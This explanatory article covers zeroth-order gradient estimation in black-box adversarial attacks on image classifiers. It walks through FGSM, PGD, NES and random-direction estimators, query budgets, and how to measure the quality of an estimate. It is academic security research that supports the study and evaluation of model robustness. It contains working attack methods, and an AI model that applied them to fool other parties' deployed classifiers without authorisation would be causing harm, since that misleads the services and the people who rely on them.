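# Quality measures for zeroth-order gradient estimates in black-box adversarial attacks

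## What is a zeroth-order gradient estimate, and why does an attacker need one?

A zeroth-order gradient estimate approximates a function's gradient using only values of the function. In research on the security of machine learning, the function measures how badly a classifier does on one input, and an attacker wants its gradient to help make the classifier fail. The attacker can send inputs to the model and read its answers but cannot see its internals, so the attacker uses an estimate in place of the true gradient, which anyone with full access to the model could compute exactly. Researchers who study the quality of these estimates ask how close they come to the true gradient, how many queries that accuracy requires (a query is one input sent to the model, together with its answer), and whether a closer estimate makes the attack more likely to succeed.

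The basic methods date from 2017 to 2019 and were tested on image classifiers of that time, such as Inception-v3, which sorts photographs into the ImageNet classes. Those classifiers are now outdated, but the estimators are still in use.

### The attack when the gradient is available

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The size of the change, measured by a chosen norm, must stay within a perturbation limit ε. Under the l-infinity norm, no coordinate may change by more than ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.05 lets every colour value in the picture change by up to a twentieth of its range. Under the l2 norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker may change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label.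 A targeted attack is harder because it must produce one particular wrong label.

The attacker also needs a single number that rises as the classifier gets closer to the mistake. This is the attack loss, f(x). One choice is the cross-entropy loss that engineers use in training. Another is a margin: the logarithm of the strongest wrong class's score minus the logarithm of the right class's score, which turns positive at the moment the label flips. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, took logarithms because a well-trained network often puts nearly all its probability on one class, which swamps the other scores. (Some papers flip the sign and drive the loss down instead. Nothing else changes.)

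Suppose first that the attacker holds the model, the white-box case. Backpropagation, the routine that engineers use to train the network, then gives the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input: one number per input coordinate, for how fast the loss rises as that coordinate grows. A small change d raises the loss by about the inner product g · d, and the attacker wants the d within the limit that makes this largest. Under the l-infinity norm the answer is to move every coordinate by the full ε, each in the direction of its own gradient entry's sign:

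x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They attribute the large effect of such a small change to the way its effects add up across the input dimensions. In a linear model whose D weights have average size m, the step changes the output by εmD. The limit ε stays the same for larger images, while D, the input dimension, can reach hundreds of thousands. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one step raised a simple softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

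Deep networks are only roughly linear, so attackers usually prefer many small steps to one large one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes g after each step and, if the total change exceeds the limit, moves the input back to the nearest permitted point. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presented PGD as the strongest attack that uses only local gradient information, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. Each step follows sign(g) under the l-infinity norm and g divided by its length under the l2 norm, so even a thousandfold error in the length of g does not affect the attack if the direction is right.

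### Replacing the gradient with queries

A company that sells predictions over the internet usually keeps its network's weights private, so an attacker can't compute the gradient g by backpropagation. The attacker can instead use the gradient of their own surrogate model and hope that it also works against the company's network, or estimate g from the network's answers to queries.

The building block is the finite difference. Pick a probe direction u and a small distance s, the smoothing radius. Query the model at x and at x + s u, and compute

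(f(x + s u) − f(x)) / s

As s shrinks, this tends to the directional derivative along u, the rate at which the loss changes in that direction, which equals g · u. Two queries therefore estimate one inner product with the unknown gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, point out that a smaller s is more accurate in principle but less reliable in practice, because of limited numerical precision and noise, so the attacker has to tune it.

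The obvious method is to set u to each coordinate direction in turn. Each difference gives one entry of g, so the full estimate takes D probes plus the one query at x. Inception-v3 takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, so D is 268,203 and one gradient requires 268,204 queries. Chen and colleagues used a symmetric version, which queries x + s u and x − s u and divides the difference by 2s. This is more accurate but takes 536,406 queries, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) noted in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that Clarifai, which sells an image-recognition service, charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, one symmetric gradient for an Inception-sized image costs nearly $1,300.

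Chen and colleagues' attack reduced the number of queries by estimating 128 coordinates at a time and updating those pixels immediately. It also searched over a much smaller image, which it then enlarged to full size. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (2018), Bhagoji, He and colleagues shifted random groups of pixels together and gave every pixel in a group the same averaged gradient estimate. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, both collections of small images, this and a related shortcut brought untargeted one-step attacks close to 90% success with 200 to 800 queries per image.

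A grouped probe is already a direction that touches many pixels at once. The random gradient-free method, RGF, touches all of them. The attacker draws q random directions, measures the finite difference along each, multiplies each difference by its own direction, and averages:

ĝ = (1/q) · Σ [(f(x + s uᵢ) − f(x)) / s] · uᵢ

Directions along which the loss rises get a positive weight and directions along which it falls get a negative one, so the sum tends to point towards g. The estimate takes q + 1 queries, whatever D is. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) shows that each term becomes (g · uᵢ) uᵢ as s goes to zero. Averaged over all possible draws, that vector points exactly along g. If the probes have length one and no preferred direction, the average is g/D. This is far too short, but the length doesn't matter to an attacker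 who normalises the step anyway. Any particular draw is far from the average, and using a larger q reduces this error.

Natural evolution strategies (NES) give nearly the same formula through a different derivation. Ilyas and colleagues differentiated the average of the loss over Gaussian noise around x, which again produces a weighted sum of random directions. They drew the directions in pairs, u and −u. Each pair requires two queries, and any part of the loss that is equal on both sides of x cancels out.

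If an attacker has a query budget of Q for one input and each step needs a gradient estimate that takes N queries, the attack can take Q/N steps. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted NES attacks against Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation limit of 0.05 in the l-infinity norm and a cap of a million queries per image. The attacks succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries for the whole attack. A single symmetric coordinate-wise gradient estimate would take about 46 times as many. Used in pairs, 11,550 queries probe only about 5,800 directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions, so the estimates used in these attacks must have missed most of g.

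### An estimate in three dimensions

Suppose the loss is f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃. It is linear, so its gradient is g = (2, −1, 2) everywhere, with length 3. The attacker knows none of this and starts at x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where a query returns 1.5. Let s = 0.1.

Three more queries, each increasing a different coordinate by 0.1, return 1.7, 1.4 and 1.7. Subtracting 1.5 from each and dividing by 0.1 gives (2, −1, 2). The four queries recover g exactly, though a curved loss would leave a small error.

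Now try random directions. Say the first two draws are u₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and u₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), both of length one. The queries return 1.54 and 1.60, which makes the directional derivatives 0.4 and 1.0, and the estimate is

ĝ = ½ · [0.4 · (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.0 · (0, 0.6, 0.8)] = (0.12, 0.46, 0.40)

The second entry has the wrong sign. The cosine similarity between ĝ and g, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, is 0.31, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. An l2 step of length ε along ĝ raises the loss by 0.93ε, compared with 3ε for the same step along g. This ratio is also 0.31 because, for a linear loss, the cosine equals the fraction of the largest possible gain that an l2 step along ĝ achieves. The sign step does better here, with a gain of 3ε out of a possible 5ε.

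A third draw, u₃ = (0.6, 0, 0.8), returns 1.78, which gives a directional derivative of 2.8. The average over three probes is (0.64, 0.31, 1.01), and the cosine jumps to 0.81. Much of that increase is luck, because u₃ happens to lie close to g. The second component of the estimate still has the wrong sign. Paired probes would give the same estimate in this example but use more queries. The query at x − 0.1u₁ returns 1.46, and (1.54 − 1.46)/0.2 is 0.4, as before.

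Counting the query at x, the attacker has used four queries to get an imperfect estimate. Testing each coordinate would have given a perfect one with the same number of queries, so random directions are the worse choice with three inputs. With 268,203 inputs, testing every coordinate is impractical, and an attacker who stops early has estimates for only a few pixels. A few random probes at least give a guess for every pixel.

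### What the model returns, and who can check the estimate

To compute f, the attacker needs the model's scores for its classes, or at least for the top few. Attacks with this access are called score-based. A label-only model (many papers write "decision-based") returns only the predicted class, so the finite difference is almost always zero, because a small shift rarely changes the label. The attacker has to work close to the boundary between two classes or build a substitute score from many labels. Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute score in attacks on 100 images and succeeded on 90% of them, with a median of 2.7 million queries, more than 200 times their score-based figure. Label-only attacks now need far fewer queries, but *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still contrasts score-based attacks that can succeed within dozens of queries with label-only attacks that take thousands.

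In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used the paired random-direction estimator to attack DeepSeek-OCR, which reads the image of a page and returns its text, but no scores or class label. They used only that text, and their loss was the similarity between the text before and after they changed the image. Each step used four pairs of Gaussian probes, and 20 steps took at most 181 queries per page. They had to choose the smoothing radius carefully because rounding and JPEG compression can erase a small shift before it reaches the model. In the pilot, none of the nine completed pages met the success threshold.

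Sun and colleagues remark that the attacker can never observe the true gradient, which holds for every attack of this kind. An attacker can use a query to learn whether a step raised the loss, but cannot tell how much more a better direction would have raised it. A researcher who has the model can check the estimates by running the attack through queries alone, saving the estimates, and then computing g by backpropagation at the same points to compare. This check doesn't work for DeepSeek-OCR, even though its weights are public, because a loss computed from strings changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient to compare with the estimate.

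### Three ways to report the outcome

Success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong within a stated perturbation limit and query budget. A success rate reported without both numbers is not very informative, because almost any method can score well with a large enough budget.

Researchers also report mean queries, often over successful attacks only, and this can make the better attack look worse. Ilyas and colleagues, in *Prior Convictions*, compared NES with a "bandit" method that carries information over from one step to the next. These are their untargeted l-infinity attacks on Inception-v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries:

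| | NES | Bandit method |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 77.8% | 88.4% |
| Mean queries, successful attacks only | 1,735 | 1,781 |
| Mean queries, images on which NES succeeded | 1,735 | 1,214 |
| Mean queries, each failure counted as 10,000 | about 3,570 | about 2,730 |

In the second row, NES averages slightly fewer queries because the bandit method also succeeds on harder images, which raise its average. On the images that NES could handle, the bandit method needs about 30% fewer queries. The last row follows from the first two if every failed attack is counted as using the full query limit, as in *STROKE* (2026).

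Final distortion, the size of the change in the finished adversarial example, matters most for attacks that set no limit on it in advance. ZOO, for example, minimises the squared distance from the original image plus a weighted attack loss, so two attacks of this kind may both succeed on every image and still differ in how visible the change is. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) handles misclassification and distortion in separate phases. It uses one random probe per gradient estimate until the label first flips, and only then can it use more probes, which give more accurate estimates, to reduce the distortion. Together with a search over a smaller image space, this cut mean queries by at least 93% compared with ZOO, at a similar success rate.

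## How is the closeness of an estimate to the true gradient measured?

Researchers use a single score to measure how close an estimate ĝ is to the true gradient g, where each is a list of D numbers. Several scores are in use, and which of two estimates counts as closer can depend on the score used.

In the table below, ‖g‖ is the Euclidean length of g, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and sign(ĝ) is the vector of the signs (+1 or −1) of the estimate's entries. E is the average over the estimator's random draws. The last column gives the score of a random direction chosen without any queries.

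| Measure | Formula | Range | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | ĝ · g / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖) | −1 to 1 | averages 0, typical size 1/√D |
| Expected inner product | E[ĝ · g], with ‖ĝ‖ = 1 | −‖g‖ to ‖g‖ | 0 |
| Raw squared error | E‖ĝ − g‖² | 0 upwards | (1 + r²)‖g‖² for a guess r times as long as g |
| Scale-free error | smallest E‖g − bĝ‖² over all b ≥ 0 | 0 to ‖g‖² | ‖g‖² |
| Squared alignment | 1 − scale-free error / ‖g‖² | 0 to 1 | 0 |
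| Sign agreement | share of coordinates with the right sign | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Directional derivative along the signs | sign(ĝ) · g | −‖g‖₁ to ‖g‖₁ | averages 0, typical size ‖g‖ |

### Cosine similarity and the inner product

In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly always almost perpendicular to g. The squared entries of a random unit vector sum to one, so each averages 1/D, and by symmetry so does its squared component along g. The cosine of a random guess therefore has a typical size of 1/√D, which is 0.0019 for the 268,203 inputs of Inception-v3 and 0.036 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. A cosine of 0.02 is about ten times the chance level on Inception-v3 but below it on MNIST, so a cosine is hard to interpret without knowing D.

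Half of all random directions point downhill, meaning their inner product with the true gradient g is negative. Finite-difference estimates avoid this when the smoothing radius is small. As Cheng and colleagues note in a proof, the inner product of g with the random gradient-free estimate is then the average of (g · uᵢ)² over the probe directions uᵢ, which can't be negative. With a single probe, the estimate is a random direction, which the attacker reverses if the loss shows that it points downhill.

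*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas et al.) defines the attacker's problem as finding a unit vector ĝ with the largest possible E[ĝ · g] from a limited number of queries. This expected inner product is the expected cosine multiplied by ‖g‖, or the expected rate at which the loss rises per unit of distance moved along ĝ. At any one point, the inner product and the cosine rank estimators identically, but their averages over several images can rank them differently. Suppose ‖g‖ is 10 on one image and 0.1 on another. Estimator A has cosines of 0.1 and 0.5 on them, and estimator B has 0.2 and 0.1. A has the higher mean cosine (0.30 against 0.15), but B has the higher mean inner product (about 1.0 against 0.53) because the image with the larger gradient contributes nearly all of it.

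### Why raw squared error misleads

Statisticians usually judge an estimator by its expected squared distance from the true value. Cheng and colleagues point out that the earlier analysis behind AutoZOOM also used this measure. It combines errors in direction with errors in length, but the attacker discards the estimate's length.

Take the random gradient-free estimate with Gaussian probes, whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance one. With a vanishing smoothing radius, the average of each term (g · u)u is exactly g, so the estimator is unbiased. Its error is nevertheless enormous. Choose the axes so that g lies along the first one. The squared length of one term is then ‖g‖² · u₁² · (u₁² + u₂² + … + u_D²). The product u₁² · u₁² averages 3 and each of the D − 1 other products averages 1, which makes (D + 2)‖g‖² in total. Subtracting the squared length of the mean leaves a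 variance of (D + 1)‖g‖², and averaging q independent terms divides that by q:

E‖ĝ − g‖² = ((D + 1)/q) · ‖g‖²

For Inception-v3 and q = 50, this error is about 5,364 times ‖g‖². The zero vector, which requires no queries, has an error of exactly ‖g‖². By this measure, it is more than 5,000 times better than an estimate that took 51 queries, although it gives the attacker no direction to move in.

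Scaling the same probes to length one reduces the expected squared error to 0.99999‖g‖², slightly below the error of an all-zero estimate. The direction of the estimate hardly changes, because Gaussian vectors with this many entries all have almost the same length, so scaling them mostly just divides the estimate by D. Two estimates that would lead to practically the same attack therefore differ in squared error by a factor of over 5,000.

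### Scale-free error and squared alignment

Cheng and colleagues repaired the measure by letting the evaluator rescale the estimate before taking the distance:

L(ĝ) = min over b ≥ 0 of E‖g − bĝ‖²

The measure requires b ≥ 0 because an attacker steps in the direction of ĝ. If b could be negative, an estimator that always pointed directly opposite the true gradient would get a perfect score.

Expanding the square gives

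E‖g − bĝ‖² = ‖g‖² − 2b (g · E[ĝ]) + b² E‖ĝ‖²

This is a parabola in b. If g · E[ĝ] is positive, the lowest point is at b = (g · E[ĝ]) / E‖ĝ‖², and the error there is

L(ĝ) = ‖g‖² − (g · E[ĝ])² / E‖ĝ‖²

Dividing by ‖g‖² and subtracting the result from one gives the squared alignment:

1 − L(ĝ)/‖g‖² = (g · E[ĝ])² / (‖g‖² · E‖ĝ‖²)

If g · E[ĝ] is zero or negative, the best b is zero, the error stays at ‖g‖² and the squared alignment is zero.

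For the Gaussian estimate with q = 50, the best b and the squared alignment are both 1/5,365, or about 0.00019. This corresponds to a cosine of about 0.014, which is small but about seven times the chance level. The raw error of 5,364‖g‖² came almost entirely from the estimate's length. Rescaling removes this effect and leaves an error of 0.9998‖g‖², slightly less than the zero vector's error of ‖g‖².

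For a fixed estimate with a positive cosine, squared alignment is the cosine squared. For a random estimate, the same constant b applies to every draw, even when a different b would fit a particular draw better, so squared alignment never exceeds the mean squared cosine. If the estimator always returns a unit vector and its mean cosine isn't negative, squared alignment equals the square of the mean cosine, which is the mean squared cosine minus the variance of the cosine. At a given point, the scale-free error therefore ranks such estimators in the same order as the expected inner product of Ilyas and colleagues.

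A random guess has an average squared cosine of 1/D but a squared alignment of zero, because it points downhill as often as uphill and no positive b helps. One finite difference is enough to determine whether the guess points uphill or downhill, which raises the squared alignment to 1/D. For estimates built from queries, the difference between the two measures is usually negligible. Cheng and colleagues approximate the expected cosine by the square root of the squared alignment and report that this works well in practice, since neither the cosine nor the length of the estimate varies much between draws.

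### Counting signs and weighing them

An attack under the l-infinity norm uses only the signs of the estimate, so counting the correct ones seems natural. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) computed sign agreement as 1 − H/D, where H is the Hamming distance (the number of coordinates in which two sign vectors differ) and D is the total number of coordinates. Random guessing gets about half the signs right, with a typical deviation of 1/(2√D). For Inception-v3 this deviation is a tenth of a percentage point, so 51% agreement would be far above chance.

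Comparing the signs of two gradients requires a rule for entries that are exactly zero. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly allow only +1 and −1, on the grounds that the gradients of deep networks are not sparse. An estimate can still be sparse, for example if an attacker tests coordinates one at a time and stops early. The score then depends on how the evaluator fills in the untested entries.

There is a bigger problem. Let g = (10, 1, 1, 1), and compare two estimates:

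| Estimate | Signs right | Cosine with g | sign(ĝ) · g |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1, 1, 1) | 3 of 4 | −0.345 | −7 |
| (1, −1, −1, −1) | 1 of 4 | +0.345 | +7 |

Moving every coordinate by ε in the direction of the estimate's sign lowers the loss by 7ε for the estimate with three correct signs and raises it by 7ε for the estimate with only one. The large first coordinate affects the loss more than the other three together, but sign agreement gives all four equal weight.

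The directional derivative along the sign vector fixes this by weighting each sign by the size of its coordinate:

sign(ĝ) · g = (sum of |gᵢ| where the sign is right) − (sum of |gᵢ| where it is wrong)

Its largest possible value is ‖g‖₁, which is 13 in the example. Dividing by ‖g‖₁ puts the measure on a scale from −1 to 1.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly describe minimising the Hamming distance and maximising the directional derivative as equivalent, because the vector of correct signs achieves both. That vector does achieve both, but an attacker with a limited budget only ever has imperfect vectors, and the two measures can rank those differently unless all the coordinates of g have the same magnitude.

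One toy experiment tested how accurately the number of wrong signs in an estimate can be worked out from the directional derivative. It used linear losses with 5 or 10 inputs and measured about a quarter of the gradient's coordinates. The result was exact when all coordinates had the same magnitude, but could be off by as much as half the number of inputs when there were several different magnitudes.

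For real networks, the gradient's coordinate sizes are shown in histograms for 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and are described as concentrated, with some exceptions. But whether one coordinate's sign outweighs many others depends on the ratio between their sizes, so this isn't quite the evidence needed. On one MNIST image, the sizes lie between 0 and 0.002, which is a narrow range in absolute terms, but one coordinate in that range can still be a hundred times larger than another.

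### Which measure suits which step

For an l2 attack, the cosine is the natural measure because it equals the fraction of the best possible first-order gain, as in the three-input example. For an l-infinity attack, the step is ε · sign(ĝ), and the gain is about ε times the directional derivative along sign(ĝ). Dividing that derivative by ‖g‖₁ gives the fraction of the best possible gain. The expected inner product covers both cases if "unit vector" means a vector of unit length in the attack's norm.

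An estimate can have a high cosine with the true gradient and still give a bad sign step. Let the true gradient be g = (2, 1, 1, 1) and the estimate be ĝ = (10, −1, −1, −1). Their cosine is 0.63, so an l2 step along ĝ achieves 63% of the best gain. But sign(ĝ) is (1, −1, −1, −1), and the directional derivative along it is 2 − 3 = −1, so the l-infinity step lowers the loss. Most of the estimate's length is in the first coordinate, which has the correct sign, but taking signs discards the magnitudes. Evaluating an l-infinity attack with the cosine of ĝ therefore measures a vector that the attack does not follow. The cosine between sign(ĝ) and g would solve this problem because, for a given g, it is proportional to the directional derivative along sign(ĝ).

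Conversely, sign vectors make poor l2 steps if the coordinates of g differ a lot in size. Even with every sign correct, a sign vector has a cosine of only 13/(2 · √103) ≈ 0.64 with g = (10, 1, 1, 1). Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly give this as the reason why their attack, SignHunter, which estimates only signs, does worse under the l2 norm. Their l2 limit on MNIST was 3. Within that limit, a sign vector changes each of the 784 pixels by about 0.1, whereas other attacks could change nine important pixels by 1 each.

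### An "impressive" error with a poor cosine

*Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Sahu, Shukla and Kolter, 2020) reported a good squared error and a poor cosine for the same estimates. Sahu et al. observed that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries, and modelled g as a draw from a Gaussian distribution with such correlations (a Gaussian Markov random field). Their estimate is the mean of g under this model, given the query results. They tested it on VGG16-bn, an ImageNet classifier with D = 150,528, using a sample of 500 images and 200 queries per image.

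The paper calls the mean squared error "impressive" but says the cosine similarity shows that the estimate's direction does not quite match the true gradient's. The attack did nearly as well as white-box FGSM, succeeding on 88% of the correctly classified images compared with 93% for FGSM.

Could both findings be true? The definition matters here. Sahu and colleagues describe the error as that of the normalised estimated gradient with respect to the normalised true gradient. They give no formula. If "normalised" means divided by the Euclidean length, as it usually does, both vectors have length one and

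‖ĝ − g‖² = 1 + 1 − 2 ĝ · g = 2(1 − cosine)

If the estimate and the true gradient are both scaled to unit length, the squared distance between them equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. The squared distance is therefore 2 when they are at a right angle and 4 when they point in opposite directions, and a lower cosine always means a larger squared distance.

A small mean squared error between the normalized estimate and the normalized true gradient does not show that the estimate is good, because averaging divides their squared distance by the number of coordinates, D. For D = 150,528, two vectors at a right angle have a squared distance of 2 but a mean squared error of only 0.0000133. The error is 0.0000120 at a cosine of 0.1 and 0.0000266 when the estimate points in exactly the wrong direction.

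This is probably what happened, though the paper's wording leaves it unclear. "Mean squared error" often means an average over coordinates, but the mean could also be over the images alone. In that case, a poor cosine would have put the error close to 2, which would be hard to describe as impressive. The formula would also fail if the vectors were normalised differently, such as by dividing by the largest entry. If the vectors did have unit length, the squared error adds no information about a single estimate beyond the cosine, and it is small because of the number of pixels.

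### Choices that change the reported number

Two researchers can apply the same formula to the same attack and report different values, for example because they use different losses. Let p be the model's class probabilities, z the scores from which it computes them, and y the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the sum, over every wrong class j, of pⱼ times the gradient of (zⱼ − z_y). The gradient of the logarithmic margin is the gradient of (zⱼ − z_y) for the strongest wrong class alone. The two gradients point in nearly the same direction if that class holds nearly all of the probability assigned to wrong classes, but otherwise they generally don't. If the attack queries the margin and the evaluator backpropagates the cross-entropy, even a perfect estimate of the margin's gradient can have a cosine well below 1.

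The measurement also depends on whether the evaluator compares the raw vectors or their signs. For two sign vectors, the cosine is twice the fraction of matching signs, minus one. On MNIST, Sahu and colleagues found cosines centred around 0.3 with 40 queries and around 0.2 with 200. They describe these as cosines between the "adversarial directions" of their attack and of white-box FGSM, which suggests that they compared sign vectors, since FGSM moves along the signs of the gradient. If so, the attack got about 65% of the signs right with 40 queries and about 60% with 200. If they compared the raw vectors, the fraction of correct signs cannot be determined from the cosines.

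The true gradient changes as the attack moves the image, so the evaluator must choose where to compare estimates with it. Cheng and colleagues ran one attack on Inception-v3 and, at the points it visited, computed the estimates that other settings of their method would have given. This compared all settings against the same gradients. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly instead plotted cosine and sign agreement against the number of queries while each attack followed its own path. Their curves describe the attacks as they ran but are less useful for comparing estimators. On ImageNet, SignHunter refines one sign vector at the original image for the whole budget of 10,000 queries, while their l-infinity version of NES moves the image after every 100 finite differences. After 1,000 queries, SignHunter's estimate uses all 1,000, while the NES estimate uses only the latest batch.

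Anyone averaging over images has to decide how to count an image once the attack on it has succeeded. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly carry its last estimate forward through the rest of the plot. They say this is why SignHunter's l-infinity curves level off, because most of the attacks end within the first few queries and their estimates stop improving after that. If the finished images were dropped instead, the average would increasingly describe the images that are hardest to attack.

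The evaluator must also choose which gradient to treat as the true one. Because the attacker samples the loss at some distance from x, the NES estimate converges, as the number of probes grows, to the gradient of the loss averaged over Gaussian noise around x, which can differ from g. For example, f(x) = x₁ + x₂³ has g = (1, 0) at the origin, but averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation s changes the gradient to (1, 3s²). With s = 0.5 this is (1, 0.75), so an estimate made with unlimited queries would have a cosine of 0.8 with g and 1 with the gradient of the averaged loss.

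Radii vary widely in practice. Cheng and colleagues proved their formulas for a radius approaching zero, and in their experiments they shifted pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, by about 0.0001 on average. SignHunter's l-infinity attack on ImageNet shifts every pixel value by 0.05, the full perturbation limit. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly nonetheless compare the signs it estimates with those of the gradient at a single point, so a low score can come from the curvature of the loss as well as from too few queries.

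## How does alignment change with the number of queries?

If an attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance and probes in random directions, the squared cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is q/(D + q − 1), where q is the number of probe directions and D the number of inputs. While q is much smaller than D, this is roughly q/D, so the cosine similarity grows with the square root of q, and four times as many probes are needed to double the similarity. On a 299 by 299 colour image, 10,000 probes give a cosine similarity of only about 0.19.

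### Deriving the formula

Cheng and colleagues proved a theorem for unit-length probes drawn from any distribution, and the formula above is the case in which every direction is equally likely. The theorem treats the loss as linear over the length of a probe, an approximation that becomes accurate for any differentiable loss as the smoothing radius shrinks. Each probe then contributes the vector (g · uᵢ)uᵢ, and ĝ is the average of q such vectors.

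Squared alignment is (g · E[ĝ])² / (‖g‖² · E‖ĝ‖²), so the derivation needs E[ĝ] and E‖ĝ‖². Each of the q terms in ĝ has expectation g/D, so their mean does too, and g · E[ĝ] = ‖g‖²/D.

For E‖ĝ‖², multiply out the squared length of the sum. This produces q products of a term with itself and q(q − 1) products of two different terms. Because u has length one, a term's squared length is just (g · u)², which averages ‖g‖²/D. Two different terms are independent, so their inner product averages (g/D) · (g/D) = ‖g‖²/D². Dividing the total by q² gives

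E‖ĝ‖² = (1/q²) · [q · ‖g‖²/D + q(q − 1) · ‖g‖²/D²] = ‖g‖² · (D + q − 1) / (qD²)

Now put both averages into the definition. The factors of ‖g‖ and D² cancel:

squared alignment = (‖g‖²/D)² / (‖g‖² · ‖g‖² · (D + q − 1)/(qD²)) = q/(D + q − 1)

*Adaptive directional gradients for parameterised quantum circuits* (2026) derives the same denominator for a different problem. When each probe's entries are +1 or −1 at random, the estimate's mean squared length is (N + V − 1)/V times the gradient's squared length, for N parameters and V probes. With Gaussian probes the factor is (N + V + 1)/V, a negligible difference for images.

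The error comes from the directions that the attacker has not probed, so measuring each probe more accurately would not help. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) points out that the variance grows with D even when every directional derivative is exact.

For large D, this ratio of averages is close to the mean squared cosine, which *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses instead. With 50 probes on Inception-v3, the cosine averages about 0.0136, with a typical deviation of 0.0014 between draws, and the square root of the formula is 0.0137. The cosine varies much more between draws when there are few inputs. In the earlier three-input example, two probes gave a cosine of 0.31 and three gave 0.81, while the square root of the formula is 0.71 for two probes and 0.77 for three.

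### From probes to queries

With q probes, one-sided differences take q + 1 queries and paired ones take 2q. The table gives the square root of the squared alignment, which approximates the expected cosine, for Inception-v3 (D = 268,203) and for the 32 by 32 colour images of CIFAR-10 (D = 3,072). In the orthogonal columns, the probes are at right angles to one another.

| Probes | Queries, one-sided | Queries, paired | Inception-v3, independent | Inception-v3, orthogonal | CIFAR-10, independent | CIFAR-10, orthogonal |
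|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 50 | 51 | 100 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 2,000 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 3,072 | 3,073 | 6,144 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 20,000 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.87 | n/a |
| 268,203 | 268,204 | 536,406 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.99 | n/a |

Solving the formula for the number of independent probes gives about c²D/(1 − c²) for a cosine of c. On Inception-v3, a cosine of 0.5 requires about 89,000 probes and a cosine of 0.9 requires about 1.1 million.

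For the same number of queries, pairing lowers the expected cosine by a factor of about √2. An attacker with 10,000 queries for one estimate can expect a cosine of 0.19 from 9,999 one-sided probes, or 0.135 from 5,000 pairs. Jansen (2022), in *An Empirical Look at Gradient-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, tried to use fewer than q + 1 queries by subtracting the loss at the previous step's probe instead of querying x. This takes q queries, but the difference also includes the effects of the change in the image between steps and of the old probe direction. After tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), Jansen concluded that it was not a viable way to save queries.

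The q in the formula is the number of probes used for one estimate, not for the whole attack. An attack that divides 10,000 one-sided probes among 100 separate estimates has a cosine of about 0.019 at every step, unless it carries information over from one estimate to the next. A single estimate using all 10,000 probes would have a cosine of about 0.19. These values don't establish whether many poorly aligned steps are better than a few well-aligned ones.

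For an l-infinity attack, these cosines imply very modest sign agreement. On Inception-v3, the estimated sign of a gradient entry of root-mean-square size is correct about 50.5% of the time with 50 probes and about 58% with 10,000. The sign is correct more often for larger entries.

### Orthogonal probes

Independent random probes overlap slightly, so averaging counts the shared part more than once. If the attacker makes the probes orthogonal, the sum of the terms (g · uᵢ)uᵢ is the projection of g onto the space they span. A random q-dimensional space contains on average a fraction q/D of the squared length of g, so the average squared alignment is q/D. At q = D it reaches 1, compared with about one half for independent probes.

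*Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) gives a formula that shows how overlap between probes adds to the error. It applies to the plain sum of s independent terms in n dimensions, with probes of about unit length. The expected squared error is ‖g‖² with no probes, falls to about three quarters of that at s = n/2, and returns to ‖g‖² at s = n because the overlaps make the sum too long. At s = n, halving the sum would halve the error, and using orthogonal probes would eliminate it.

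Testing coordinates one by one is a special case of using orthogonal directions, where the directions are the coordinate axes. A random subset of q coordinates also gives a mean squared cosine of q/D, but if a few pixels dominate the gradient, the squared cosine depends heavily on whether the subset includes them. Randomly oriented directions avoid most of this variation.

The attacker doesn't need to draw orthogonal probes, because least squares can correct for overlaps between probes. *The Multi-Query Paradox in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Lin, Song and Xu, 2025) compares least squares with averaging for Gaussian probes. The expected squared error is (D − q)/D · ‖g‖² for least squares and (D + 1)/q · ‖g‖² for averaging.

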